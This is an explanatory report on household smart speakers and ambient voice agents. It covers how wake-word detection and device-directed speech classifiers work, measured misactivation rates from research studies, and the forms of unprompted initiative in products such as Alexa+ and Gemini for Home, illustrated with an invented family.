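# When household voice assistants speak or act without being asked

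## What ambient voice agents are and what counts as unprompted

An ambient voice agent is an assistant that stays on in a room, listens continuously and takes its instructions mainly by voice. Most people know it as the smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Examples include Amazon's Echo, which runs the assistant Alexa, and the speakers on which Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home. Some models add a screen or a camera. Amazon announced the Echo in 2014. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2020) reports that makers had shipped more than 30 million smart speakers within three years of that announcement. Amazon (2025), on a page it updated in July 2026, puts the number of Alexa devices alone at over 600 million.

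Designers built household voice assistants to answer requests, but the devices also sometimes speak or switch off a lamp when nobody in the room has asked for anything. This can be a mistake, a response to a request made the day before, or an action the software initiated.

### From microphone to reply

Miksik and colleagues describe how voice assistants worked in 2018, and the outline still holds for an ordinary request. While the device is idle, a small program on it runs constantly, solely to recognise the wake word, the word or phrase (such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google") that should start an interaction. When the program finds a match, the device activates, meaning it starts treating sound as a request. On an Echo, a cyan spotlight then appears on a blue ring, according to Amazon's *What Do the Lights on Your Echo Speaker Mean?* The device streams the speech that follows to a server, where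 software turns it into text, works out what the person wants and composes a response. The speaker then talks, plays a song or sets a timer, and goes back to waiting.

Makers have since stopped requiring a wake word before every request. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes a setting called Continued Conversation, which keeps the assistant listening for a few seconds after an answer so that a follow-up question needs no wake word. Gemini Live, a paid feature, removes the need for wake words during a chat. In both cases, the software has to tell from the speech itself whether it is device-directed, meaning addressed to the device, or just two people talking. In its April 2026 release notes, Google (2026) reported that Gemini had become better at ignoring irrelevant speech, which helps people who use Continued Conversation.

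### One kitchen, three reasons for a voice

The examples throughout this report use one invented household. Ruth and Owen live with their fifteen-year-old daughter, Nell, and keep a smart speaker on the kitchen counter. Ruth set it up and controls its account, which holds her calendar and shopping and operates the lights, thermostat and oven. Ruth's friend Petra is staying for the weekend.

Ruth is the primary user, the person who set up the device and controls its account. Everyone else within range of the sensors is a bystander. That includes Petra, who may not even have noticed the speaker, but also Owen and Nell, who live there and talk to it every day.

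On Saturday the four of them are eating when the speaker begins to talk. Perhaps an actor on the television said something close to the wake word. That would be a misactivation, an activation that nobody intended. Perhaps Ruth asked on Friday for a reminder to put the bins out at eight, and it is now eight. That would be a standing instruction coming due, like a timer or a routine. Or perhaps the agent found an early drive in Ruth's calendar and heavy traffic on her route, and picked this moment to mention it. That would be unprompted initiative, which is speech or action that the agent begins by its own decision, without a request at that moment.

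To Petra, the three are the same event, and ordinary language doesn't distinguish them either. When Google improved its filtering of accidental wake-word triggers in June 2026, McNeal (2026) wrote in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that the change would keep Gemini from "butting into your conversations". That phrase suggests that the assistant chooses to interrupt, but in an accidental activation the detector has only mistaken another sound for "Hey Google".

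A misactivation is a detection error in which the device responds although nobody addressed it. A recording will usually show whether anybody did, and if not, the activation was wrong even if the answer was useful. Engineers can therefore count detection errors, which are either false accepts (the device responds to speech that was not meant for it) or false rejects (it ignores speech that was).

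Whether the traffic remark was a good idea is a matter of judgement that a recording can't settle. The agent may have been right about the calendar and the traffic, and still have spoken just as Petra was explaining why she had left her husband. On another evening, the same remark could save Ruth an hour. Owen and Ruth may disagree about it without either being mistaken. The part of the system responsible for this judgement is the intervention gate, which decides at each moment whether to stay silent or step in. A better wake-word detector won't fix a bad intervention gate, and misactivation figures don't measure whether people welcome an agent's initiative.

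Standing instructions are easier to classify, because a person chose both the occasion and what should happen on it. Ruth chose the time of the bin reminder, even if it interrupts dinner. The boundary has become harder to draw since May 2026, when Google let households start automations from whatever a camera sees by describing the event in ordinary words, such as a raccoon near the bin or a car door left open. The model now has to judge whether the scene fits the description. This is still a standing instruction, even if the model mistakes a cat for a raccoon, because Ruth decided what should follow when the scene fits. Some assistants also add an extra remark to an answer, such as a traffic update after a request for directions. Miksik and colleagues do not count this as initiating an interaction, because the user opened the exchange.

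In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) describe a related kind of agent, which follows a conversation between people and helps without joining in. They classify these agents by what makes them act. An agent can be always active, start when a person signals (by pressing a button on a watch, say), start under a rule such as a meeting in the calendar, or go through the recording afterwards. They report from earlier work that the version people started themselves had one-fifth as many activations as the always-active version. Letting people start the agent may therefore spare them many suggestions, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other four-fifths would have been welcome. Zhu and Callison-Burch also point out that people cannot always tell when they are about to need help.

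### A ladder of initiative

A voice agent can take initiative by blinking a light or by phoning a neighbour. The ladder below ranks forms of initiative roughly by how far the agent goes on its own. Every example is set late on the same Saturday, when the oven is still on three hours after dinner.

| Rung | What happens in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Silence | The agent registers that the oven is on and does nothing, because Owen is at the counter with a tray of biscuits. |
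| A light or chime | The ring on the speaker pulses until somebody asks why. |
| An offer | The agent asks whether anyone would like to hear a note about the kitchen. |
| A spoken remark | The agent announces that the oven has been on since seven. |
| An action after confirmation | The agent asks whether to turn the oven off, Owen agrees, and the oven goes off. |
| An action without confirmation | The agent turns the oven off. |
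| A call to someone outside the home | A smoke sensor goes off, nobody responds, and the agent phones the neighbour who has a key. |

Silence belongs on the ladder because the agent can decide to stay silent, though nobody in the kitchen can tell whether it did so or simply registered nothing. The offer is the first rung at which the agent speaks, which keeps others in the conversation from speaking. An automatic action may happen without any speech, and people may find out about it only when they reach for the oven and it is cold. A higher rung doesn't always mean more harm. Mentioning a clinic appointment in front of Petra could harm Ruth far more than turning a lamp off too early.

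Products on several of these rungs have been on sale for years. A slow yellow pulse on an Echo means a waiting message or a missed reminder. The clearest example of a product moving up the ladder is Hunches, an Alexa feature that guesses from a household's habits that something is amiss. Amazon introduced it in the United States in 2018, according to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*. If a user said "Goodnight" with a light still on, Alexa offered to turn it off and waited for a yes, spoken or tapped on a phone. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) announced that customers could let Alexa turn off the lights, start the robot vacuum, or adjust the water heater and thermostat without asking whenever it guessed that they were asleep or out. According to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart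 Home Devices On or Off*, suggestions are on by default, but customers must opt in to automatic actions.

By opting in once, Ruth would have agreed to a kind of action but left Alexa to infer when the household is asleep, so each later action would not follow from a standing instruction. If she and Owen are in bed while Nell is reading in the kitchen, Alexa may turn off the kitchen lights.

The closest thing to the top rung in Amazon's current advertising starts with a request. Amazon promises that Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models, will find a repairer for a broken oven online, arrange the visit and report back without supervision. So once asked, the agent can contact people outside the home.

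The ladder measures how far an agent goes, but not how well it times its actions. Miksik and colleagues grade devices on something closer to timing. At their lowest level, a device announces each new email as it arrives, or reads out a batch every morning, and treats every message as equally important. At the next level, it ranks messages by content and schedules them according to what is happening in the room. Worryingly, an agent could rank low on this scale and still sit high on the ladder.

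### Why a room is not a phone

Miksik and colleagues start from a difference between phones and household voice agents. A phone usually has one owner, and its notifications can wait because the owner decides when to look, what to open and what to mute. Someone in the kitchen has no such choice when a voice agent speaks, so the agent has to establish whether she is there, whether she is busy and who is with her. It has to do this without asking, since repeated questions about who is in the room would soon annoy everyone. Miksik and colleagues want such agents to speak only when confident that the person is ready to listen, and they warn that a single badly timed announcement can make someone angry. Their own prototype, a robot, moved and lit up before it spoke, to give people a moment's notice. These are design arguments from people who were building such a device, and experiments are needed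 to show how households react.

Everyone in the room also hears what the agent says. Google sells Home Brief, a daily summary of what the household's cameras recorded, which a speaker can read aloud. In Google's *What's new*, a page for business partners, the sample summary includes the line "Julie delivered flowers to Marina upstairs". That is a pleasant message on Marina's phone, but anyone in the kitchen would hear it if a speaker there read it aloud.

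One person can choose settings that affect everyone in the home. When someone switches a home to Gemini, everyone in it gets the new assistant immediately, and Google states that the home cannot switch back. Compatible devices added later will also use Gemini. The choice of voice applies to every speaker and display. Household managers decide whether guests and children may search the camera history by voice. By default, Google filters sensitive topics out of its answers to guests, which protects Petra from some replies to her own questions but not from the speaker bringing up something about her while Owen is listening.

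### What is in homes at the end of 2026

The two assistants that matter most here are Alexa+ and Gemini for Home; OpenAI's home device is still a plan.

Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month in the United States and is free with Amazon's Prime membership. As of July 2026, Amazon offered it to all customers in the United States and Canada, and in early access in eight other countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil. It became available in Japan on 29 October, according to *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (ケータイ Watch, 2026). At the CES trade show in January, Amazon (2026) reported tens of millions of Alexa+ customers. By late October, Amazon (2026) wrote that hundreds of millions of people use "the new Alexa experiences", a looser phrase that may not refer to the same group. The October range includes a version of the Echo Studio speaker with a built-in camera that lets the owner see the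 room while away.

Amazon openly advertises Alexa+'s initiative, though its message is a little inconsistent. It ends one list of the assistant's abilities with "all you have to do is ask", but further down the same page it calls Alexa+ proactive "when it's important". Its examples are suggesting that the customer leave early because of traffic and telling them that a gift they wanted is on sale. An intervention gate has to judge correctly whether a discount is important enough to interrupt dinner. At its 2025 Echo launch, Amazon added an alert that the garage is unlocked after 10 p.m., a routine that starts when the device recognises a particular person, and a greeting when someone walks up to the screen. Earlier devices had offered similar greetings. Miksik and colleagues mention two social robots, Jibo and Kuri, that could react to a face with a good morning or a joke, and whose makers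 cancelled both.

Very little of this depends on overhearing conversation. The garage alert needs the status of a lock and the time, and the greeting needs a camera. In 2025, Zhu and Callison-Burch still described home devices as limited to wake-word activation, which was fair for help based on what people say to each other.

Google's assistant is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 Google listed early access in twenty countries, and in late November it was still fixing basic faults in follow-up commands and in stopping music, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*. Google's advertising uses the word "proactive" loosely. In its launch post, *Gemini for Home*, Google calls the assistant a "proactive partner" for running a household, but the example is a user who says "Hey Google" and asks for the ingredients of pad thai to go on the shopping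 list. The assistant has to interpret that request, but it is still responding to one. Home Brief comes closer to acting unprompted, because it arrives each evening without a fresh request and the model picks which of the day's events to mention. But the household has paid for a daily summary and knows when to expect it, so by the distinction drawn above it is a standing instruction that leaves the agent some choice over the contents.

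## How a device decides that it is being addressed

A speaker that listens all day has to discard almost everything it picks up, and it does this in stages. A small program first checks for the wake word, and larger programs, often on a server, examine only the audio it lets through. The wake word makes the job much easier because the first program has to recognise only one sound.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) traced these stages on a first-generation Amazon Echo. They gained full control of the speaker, decrypted the traffic between it and Amazon's servers, and followed a request from the microphone to the reply. The Echo ran firmware from October 2019, so the exact numbers are dated, but they illustrate the kind of decision the device makes.

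### The detector on the device

That Echo constantly ran a speech recogniser that detected only the wake word and "stop". The recogniser had to be small. The model for "Computer", one of four wake words an owner could choose, took up less than two megabytes, but listening for the word still used about half of the processor's time.

The recogniser gave each candidate sound a confidence score between 0 and 1 for a match with the wake word. The Echo activated if the score was above 0.57. It classed a score between 0.1 and 0.57 as a "near miss", and the light stayed off and no audio left the device. The activation threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, so a weaker match could activate it. This is probably because the speaker's own music makes a real "Alexa" harder to recognise, and people need to be able to interrupt it.

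Sounds that resemble the wake word can also score highly. Schönherr and colleagues measured the resemblance by writing words as sequences of phones, the individual sounds of speech, and counting the changes that separate a phrase from the wake word:

*L* = (*sS* + *dD* + *iI*) / *N*

*S* is the number of phones that differ, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added and *N* the total. The weights *s*, *d* and *i* set how much each kind of change counts. When the researchers fitted the weights to words that had actually woken speakers, an added phone counted less than a fifth as much as a missing or different one (0.24, against 1.30 and 1.46), so a phrase can contain a fair amount of extra sound and still pass for the wake word. They then searched transcripts of real dinner parties for phrases a small distance from a wake word and played them in synthetic voices. "Fresh parmesan" woke a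 speaker whose wake word was "Amazon", and "my cereal" worked for "Hey Siri".

Recognising Ruth's voice would not help at this stage. Voice profiles, which a smart speaker uses to tell users apart, did not affect whether the device woke, because makers want visitors to be able to use it too.

### The check on the server

When the Echo accepted a sound as its wake word, it sent Amazon the audio with a note of where in the recording the word should be. A more powerful recogniser on the server then checked the audio for the wake word. If it detected the word, the request went ahead. Otherwise, the server sent a stop command, and the Echo's light went out one to two seconds after it had come on.

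When an Amazon device mistakenly detected its wake word, its ring flashed and it sent audio to a server that checked for the word again. A user might ignore the flash, but by then Amazon had received at least one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server made the same mistake, the upload could easily reach ten seconds or more. Amazon introduced the server check in 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft used one too.

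The server also accepted about half of the sounds that had wrongly triggered the device, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's server was much stricter and accepted only 8 of 197. Xiaomi's speaker seems to have used its server for the opposite purpose, to accept sounds that the device had narrowly rejected. It uploaded these sounds without switching on its light. This would catch some real requests that the device had missed, but it also sends speech out of the home while the device looks idle.

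Neither recogniser can screen out an advertisement in which an actor says "Alexa", because the word really was spoken. Amazon handled these cases with acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of known recordings. The Echo held 50 of them and received about 40 new ones a week, mostly for Amazon advertisements then on air, and the server compared the sound with a larger collection. Live television cannot be fingerprinted in advance, so Amazon looked for a sudden peak in devices waking to the same sound and told them all to stop. The Echo sometimes wrongly reported a match with an advertisement that was not in its database. It also regularly uploaded a record of its matches, and Schönherr and colleagues warned that Amazon could use this to work out what a household watches.

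The Echos that Amazon launched in 2025 have new chips, the AZ3 and AZ3 Pro. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes them as doing advanced speech, audio and visual processing on the device itself. According to the trade site PPC Land, the AZ3 and improved microphones make wake-word detection over 50% better than on earlier Echos. That could mean the new models miss fewer quiet requests, respond to the television less often, or both. In April 2020, Google began letting households adjust how sensitive their speakers are to the wake word, so they can choose whether to accept more missed requests or more false activations.

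### Why no threshold removes both errors

Suppose Ruth says "Alexa" with her back to the speaker and the extractor fan running, and the detector scores it 0.50. A moment later an actor on television says "a lesson", one of the phrases that wrongly activated Echos in the 2020 experiments, and the detector scores it 0.60. With a threshold of 0.57, the speaker ignores Ruth and responds to the actor. At 0.65 it would ignore both, and at 0.45 it would respond to both. No threshold would make it respond only to Ruth, because the actor has the higher score. That would require a detector that scores Ruth's "Alexa" higher than the actor's "a lesson".

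A recording's score also varies from one playing to the next. Schönherr and colleagues played every file twice because the same recording did not always wake the same speakers. The device cuts incoming sound into short windows, and the cuts fall in slightly different places each time, so a sound close to the threshold may wake the speaker one time but not another.

Engineers compare detectors by moving the threshold through its whole range and recording the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections at each setting. They often summarise the result as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the two are equal. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure for a small Apple model that decides whether a recording is meant for the assistant. The equal error rate was about 1% with the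 two-word phrase "Hey Agent", about 4% with "Agent" alone, and almost 9% for follow-up requests with no wake word.

Chi and colleagues trained the model, which has about 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to imitate a speech recogniser with 79 million. It learned to match both the larger model's internal description of the sound and its decisions. When trained without the larger model, the small one had an error of nearly 11% on follow-ups. The larger model's own error was 7.7%, so limited computing power on the device explains only part of the difficulty, and much of it comes from the lack of a wake word.

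Equal error percentages can produce very different numbers of mistakes. In an invented example, a family makes 20 requests a day and says 1,000 other things within range of the device. If the device gets 1% of each wrong, it will ignore one request every five days and respond ten times a day to talk that was not meant for it. The next section gives measured rates, but this difference is why a maker may want a threshold well above the point where the two percentages are equal.

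How high the threshold should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose operator sets the threshold according to how bad a false accept is relative to a missed request. It counts the harm of a false accept as wasted computing, since the audio then goes through speech recognition, a language model and a speech synthesiser. For Petra, the harm is that a company receives part of her conversation, which a maker who uses the formula as written will leave out.

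### Follow-up windows

The simplest way to drop the wake word is to keep listening after an answer. Amazon added this to Alexa in March 2018. MacRumors (2018) reported that the device stayed active for five seconds after its first response, with the blue ring lit, and then went back to waiting for the wake word. Amazon told customers that Alexa would act only when confident that it had heard a real command. HotHardware's *Amazon Alexa Learns Follow-Up Mode For Back-To-Back User Input, More Natural Conversation* raised the worry that it would still mistake ordinary conversation for commands.

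A device that keeps listening for a follow-up after it answers can mistake conversation for a command, because people often react to an answer by talking to each other. Suppose Ruth asks the speaker how hot the oven should be for a chicken, hears the answer, and tells Nell, "turn it on, then". Nell is standing next to the oven, but the speaker can operate it too. The speaker would ignore the remark after the follow-up window closed, but during the window it is a plausible next request because it is about the oven. An accidental activation can also set off a second one, if the device answers the television and then listens for a reply.

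Google's version, Continued Conversation, reached Gemini for Home in April 2026. In *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*, Google promises better detection of "side-talk", or conversation between people in the room. Once someone enables the feature, it works for everyone in the house, including guests. Amazon has been more cautious with Conversation Mode, which lets people talk to an Echo Show, its speaker with a screen, without the wake word. Someone has to ask for the mode each time, and it ends by itself if no request comes. A solid blue border stays on the screen while it is active.

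Google has worked repeatedly on separating follow-ups from side-talk. On 28 April 2026, it announced that Gemini had become better at telling a follow-up from a fresh command, and on 8 June that it had become better at ignoring background speech. 9to5Google's *Google Home gets another big update with app improvements* quotes Google's notes on a further update, on 23 June, which improved the filtering of background speech during Continued Conversation as well as the wake-word filtering already mentioned. Google needed both, because in an open window Owen can set the assistant off without saying anything that sounds like "Hey Google". According to the notes, Gemini would also now reliably go quiet when somebody answered one of its follow-up questions with "Stop" or "No thanks". McNeal reported that the same update opened the assistant to children, so the filter now has more voices to sort.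 Google gave no figures for these improvements, so it is hard to say how large they were.

An open listening window also makes familiar commands ambiguous. "Stop" used to have a fairly clear meaning when an alarm was ringing. In May, Google changed the command so that it silenced Gemini's answer without stopping the music behind it, and in June Google made it end a conversation. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that by October Google was fixing a fault in which Gemini took "stop" as the end of the conversation and left the alarm, timer or music running. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) reports a fix later that month for speakers that said "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had spoken to them. People in the room would find it hard to tell that fault from an agent deciding to join in.

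### Looking at the device, or walking up to it

People usually look at whoever they are talking to, so a camera can help a device tell when it is being addressed without a wake word. According to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*, a person who is facing the screen of a compatible Echo Show and is in view of its camera can interrupt Alexa+ without the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues describe an earlier prototype, built by other researchers, that activated only when someone looked towards it or raised their voice. It reduced the risk of accidental activation, but the people who tried it were uneasy about the camera.

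People often look at a kitchen screen without meaning to address the device. If Ruth reads a recipe aloud to Owen from the display, a system that relies on gaze is likely to respond, because she is facing the screen and speaking clearly. The same system would ignore a real request she made from the sink with her back to it. Amazon limits these errors by using gaze only to detect interruptions while Alexa is already talking. The likely mistake then is that Alexa stops talking when Ruth comments on the answer while still looking at the screen.

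A person's distance from a device is weaker evidence that they are addressing it than the direction of their gaze. In 2025, Amazon added a greeting for people who walk up to a screen, on the assumption that they are interested in the device. But if the screen is beside the fridge, most people who approach it will be going to the fridge.

### Working out whom a sentence is for

A third approach is to use a classifier, a program trained to distinguish speech directed at the device from other speech. It can use tone of voice, because people tend to speak more loudly, more slowly and at a higher pitch to machines than to each other. Kim and colleagues at the company Attention Labs build on this difference. However, relying on tone can cause mistakes, since someone may speak the same way when calling a person who is wearing headphones.

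The words often don't show whether someone is addressing the device, either. Kim and colleagues give the examples "turn that on", "do it again" and "what did you say", which a person could say in the same voice to a smart speaker or to a friend. They argue that a classifier given only such a sentence cannot do much better than guess, and that the missing information lies in what happened just before.

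Their system works in three steps. It first uses two or more microphones to work out where a voice is coming from and to suppress sound from other directions, such as the television. A small classifier then judges whether the utterance is addressed to the device, using its sound rather than a transcript. Finally, the system adjusts that judgement according to the recent exchange, for instance whether someone has just been talking to the device. If the resulting confidence is below the threshold, the system does nothing. The three steps take less than 150 milliseconds on an ordinary low-power processor.

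Kim and colleagues tested the system on 60 hours of English speech with several speakers present. Using sound alone, it caught 83% of the speech meant for the device, and 11% of what it passed on was meant for somebody else. With a camera, it caught 93%, and the share passed on by mistake fell to 3%. The history of the exchange mattered most. When the researchers removed the step that used it from the camera version, the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.95 to 0.57. They had deliberately included overlapping speech, quick changes of speaker and ambiguous follow-ups, so history would probably matter less in everyday use.

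Other work they cite supports the general point. Taking the previous request into account cut false alarms in follow-up conversations by 20 to 40%. In a study with wearable cameras, ten seconds of context helped a system recognise whom a speaker was addressing, but more than fifteen seconds made the results worse. Earlier speech can also mislead a system, because people switch quickly between talking to the device and talking to each other. If Ruth has just spoken to the device, it is more likely to classify her next ambiguous remark as addressed to it, even though at dinner such remarks are often meant for someone else. A full-duplex model, which listens while it talks, has to make this judgement continuously.

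### Learning from the household's reactions

All these checks take place before the device responds. People's reactions afterwards, such as shouting "stop" or carrying on talking as if nothing had happened, give further evidence. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, September 2026) describes a system from Samsung that learns from such reactions. The system can silently cancel a reply after the device has woken. This spares people the interruption, but by then the device has already recorded and transcribed what they said.

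The baseline in the experiment is a language model that receives the transcript and information about the sound and the situation, then decides whether anyone meant to wake the device. The correction layer adds a memory. If a person cancels, ignores the answer or says something like "I didn't ask you", the system treats the activation as probably false. If the device stayed silent and the person repeats the request, the system treats the silence as a mistake. It then stores a general description of the circumstances, such as the background noise, the number of words and the speed of speech, but no audio or exact words. The system adds these descriptions to the language model's instructions the next time the model evaluates an activation.

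One of the stored clues is whether a second model's transcript of the same audio agrees with the first recogniser's. If the two differ, the first recogniser may have turned a mumbled or half-heard phrase into the nearest sensible command, which then looks valid in writing.

Saraswat and colleagues tested the layer on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which human annotators had labelled 1,309 as unintentional. That share, about a third, reflects how the team put the dataset together, not how often devices wake by mistake in homes. Unlike on the Echo, a higher threshold lets more activations through, because the system suppresses an activation only if its confidence that the activation was unintentional reaches the threshold. The table compares the baseline with the corrected system. Its last column covers the 2,258 real requests that involved some difficulty, such as noise,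 background speech or unclear pronunciation.

| Threshold | False wakes intercepted: baseline, then with the layer | Real requests wrongly suppressed: baseline, then with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55%, then 43% | 21%, then 7% |
| 0.90 | 25%, then 41% | 11%, then 7% |
| 0.95 | 3%, then 18% | 0.2%, then 3% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the layer intercepts more false wakes than the baseline and suppresses fewer real requests. At 0.85 it intercepts fewer false wakes but suppresses far fewer real requests, and at 0.95 it intercepts more false wakes but suppresses more real requests. Comparing the systems at the same threshold can mislead, however, because the layer changes what a given confidence means. Comparing the corrected system at 0.85 with the baseline at 0.90 is more informative. The corrected system then intercepts 43% of false wakes instead of 25% and still suppresses fewer real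 requests, so the layer does improve the trade-off. More than half of the false wakes still get through at either of those settings.

These results include some of the interactions from which the layer had learned. To avoid this overlap, the team had the layer learn from 180 of the baseline's confident mistakes and tested it on 180 others, of which it corrected 54%. I would not read much into that number, because these were all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, and random guessing would also correct about half of them.

 

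The reactions are also ambiguous, as Saraswat and colleagues acknowledge. Silence after an answer may mean that nobody asked, or that somebody asked and was satisfied. Reactions are harder to interpret in a shared room, because the layer keeps a separate memory for each user, and the person who shouts "stop" may not be the one who made the request. If Owen cuts off an answer that Nell wanted, the system could learn to ignore the next request like hers.

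### A benchmark for ignoring speech

*Reject or Not?* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset from the Chinese appliance maker Midea for testing whether an assistant ignores speech it should not act on. The dataset contains 11,913 utterances from real device logs, each labelled as one to accept or reject. The paper gives the example of a person who says "give me the remote control" to a relative. A program that looks for command words may well act on this because it sounds like a command.

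Only 595 of the utterances belong in the reject group, so a program that accepted everything would be right 95% of the time. Midea's own method reached 96.75%, only slightly better than accepting everything. Six general-purpose language models that the team tested without further training, including GPT-5-Chat, scored between 76% and just over 90%, which is worse than accepting everything.

Midea's method accepted 99% of the commands that its appliances support. It rejected 59% of non-human sounds and 45% of utterances that people addressed to each other or to themselves. Overall, it rejected about half of the utterances it should have rejected. GPT-5-Chat did better on people's private talk, rejecting 55%, but it also rejected almost 6% of the supported commands. Because commands make up most of the dataset, those errors lowered its overall accuracy far more than the improvement on private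 talk raised it.

The dataset contains just 30 examples of such private talk, too few for a precise comparison. The largest group of rejections, with 232 examples, consists of unreasonable commands, such as setting an air conditioner to 40 degrees. These commands are addressed to the device, but it should still not carry them out. An assistant can therefore score well on this benchmark by recognising unreasonable commands, so a high score is weak evidence that it will ignore a dinner conversation.

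Midea's method uses a small language model trained on equal numbers of utterances to accept and to reject. It adds the household's recent exchanges with the assistant so the model can interpret a remark in context. It then looks up the three most similar cases from a store of the household's requests that the system had wrongly refused. These cases help the assistant learn a family's unusual ways of asking for things. But unlike Samsung's memory, the store doesn't include times when the assistant answered but should have stayed quiet.

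Men and colleagues also tested models that take in speech directly, and the results depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. With general instructions, Qwen3-Omni rejected 77% of people's private talk but accepted only 44% of supported commands. With instructions that the team had refined, it accepted 91% of the commands but rejected only 20% of the private talk. Rewording the instructions changed the trade-off between these two kinds of error, as Amazon's engineers did by changing a number. The test used synthetic speech generated from the transcripts, so the models could not use the changes in tone that occur when a person turns from talking to a machine to talking to a friend.

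## How often devices wake by mistake, and what follows

People notice a misactivation only if they are looking at the speaker when its light comes on, so few can say how often it happens at home. The best public figures come from researchers who played recordings to several speakers for days and watched the lights. They ran these tests in 2019 and 2020, on devices with older assistants than Alexa+ or Gemini for Home.

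### A million words of television

The best-known figures come from *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put seven smart speakers in a cabinet that kept out other noise. Four were Amazon Echo Dots, two each of the second and third generations. The others were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. A nearby loudspeaker played 134 hours of twelve Netflix series, just over a million words, at roughly the volume of casual conversation. The researchers played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain (without the Invoke, which was not on sale there), for 536 hours in all.

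A camera filmed the speakers' lights, which showed when each device activated and for how long. The researchers compared the film with the history of recordings that Amazon and Google show to customers, and with bursts of data leaving each speaker. They also searched the subtitles around each activation and discarded any activation where a character had said the wake word. The film matched the history for more than 96% of the misactivations. In four cases the light came on but the history showed nothing, and in three of those the speaker had apparently sent audio.

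In the American tests, a second-generation Echo Dot listening for "Echo" had the highest rate, 0.95 misactivations an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words, during the series *Riverdale*. Over all twelve series, the Invoke had the most different misactivations, with 54, followed by the same Echo Dot, with 53. Both averaged about 0.40 an hour. A third-generation Echo Dot listening for "Alexa" never went above 0.18 an hour on any series. Most devices woke less often in Britain, and rarely at the same moments as in America, perhaps because the software or the room was different.

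On every device, at least half of the misactivations lasted no more than about four seconds. But one in ten lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod, nine seconds on the Google Home Mini and eight seconds on the Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo". At the average pace of speech in these series, a person says about 22 words in ten seconds, enough to tell someone that she has left her husband and why.

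The phrases that woke the devices were often ordinary. "I'm sorry" woke the HomePod, which listens for "Hey Siri", and "I messed up" woke an Echo Dot listening for "Alexa". Others sounded nothing like a wake word, and the researchers often could not wake the device by reading the line aloud themselves. *Narcos* caused the most misactivations per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue, and mumbled or heavily accented English also caused misactivations. Dubois and colleagues suggest that people who do not speak English clearly, or who are far from the device, may be at higher risk of accidental recording.

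Most misactivations were also hard to repeat. The researchers replayed the clips that had caused them, ten more times for most devices. The typical clip woke the device fewer than a quarter of the times it was played. Ruth could say the same sentence again, see no light, and wrongly conclude that something else had woken her speaker. The Echo Dots became noticeably less likely to respond to the same clips between November 2019 and February 2020. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon's detector was adapting to the sounds it picked up, though a routine software update could have had the same effect.

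### From an hourly rate to a week in the kitchen

Suppose the television in Ruth's kitchen is on for four hours a day. At the highest rate in the experiment, the number of misactivations in a week would be:

0.95 × 4 × 7 = 26.6, or about 27

That is an upper limit for television dialogue and these devices, since it takes the worst combination of speaker and series and assumes that the family watches nothing else. At 0.40 an hour, the rate for the worst devices over all twelve series, there would be about 11 mistaken activations a week. With a third-generation Echo Dot and the wake word "Alexa", there would be at most 5.

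Even these numbers are probably too high for a family that watches each episode once. Dubois and colleagues counted every different misactivation that occurred in either of two playings, but the hourly rate is that count divided by the length of one playing. If no misactivation had occurred in both playings, the rate for a single viewing would be half as large.

Newspapers and websites have often quoted a higher figure. In February 2020, Fortune (2020) reported that smart speakers activate without permission between 1.5 and 19 times a day. The range comes from the preliminary findings of Dubois and colleagues, who had by then played 125 hours of television. A "day" meant 24 hours of television. In July 2020, they announced on their website that the finished paper's results superseded the earlier ones because they had improved their analysis. At 0.40 an hour, 24 hours of television would cause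 fewer than ten misactivations.

Television is also a poor substitute for family conversation. Its sound comes from one place and its actors mostly take turns, whereas people in a kitchen talk over each other with their backs to the device. Families also repeat certain words every day. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* lists "Alex" as a word that can wake a device by mistake, so in a home where somebody has that name, it could cause more false activations than television does. Nobody made real requests during the experiment, so it could not show how often a device mistakes the conversation after a request for a follow-up.

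### Eleven speakers and some real dinner parties

Schönherr and colleagues placed eleven speakers, from eight makers, in a soundproof room about a metre from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor taped over each speaker's indicator light. They played 24-hour samples of television series, news programmes and people reading aloud, each twice, and replayed every suspected trigger ten times to confirm that it woke the device. A further sample contained real conversation, recorded at dinner parties of four people in real homes. The table shows the accidental triggers for the seven speakers that had English wake words.

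| Wake word | Television, news and reading aloud (288 hours) | Dinner parties (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 99 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 3 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| Amazon | 57 | 10 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 1 |
| Cortana | 197 | 1 |

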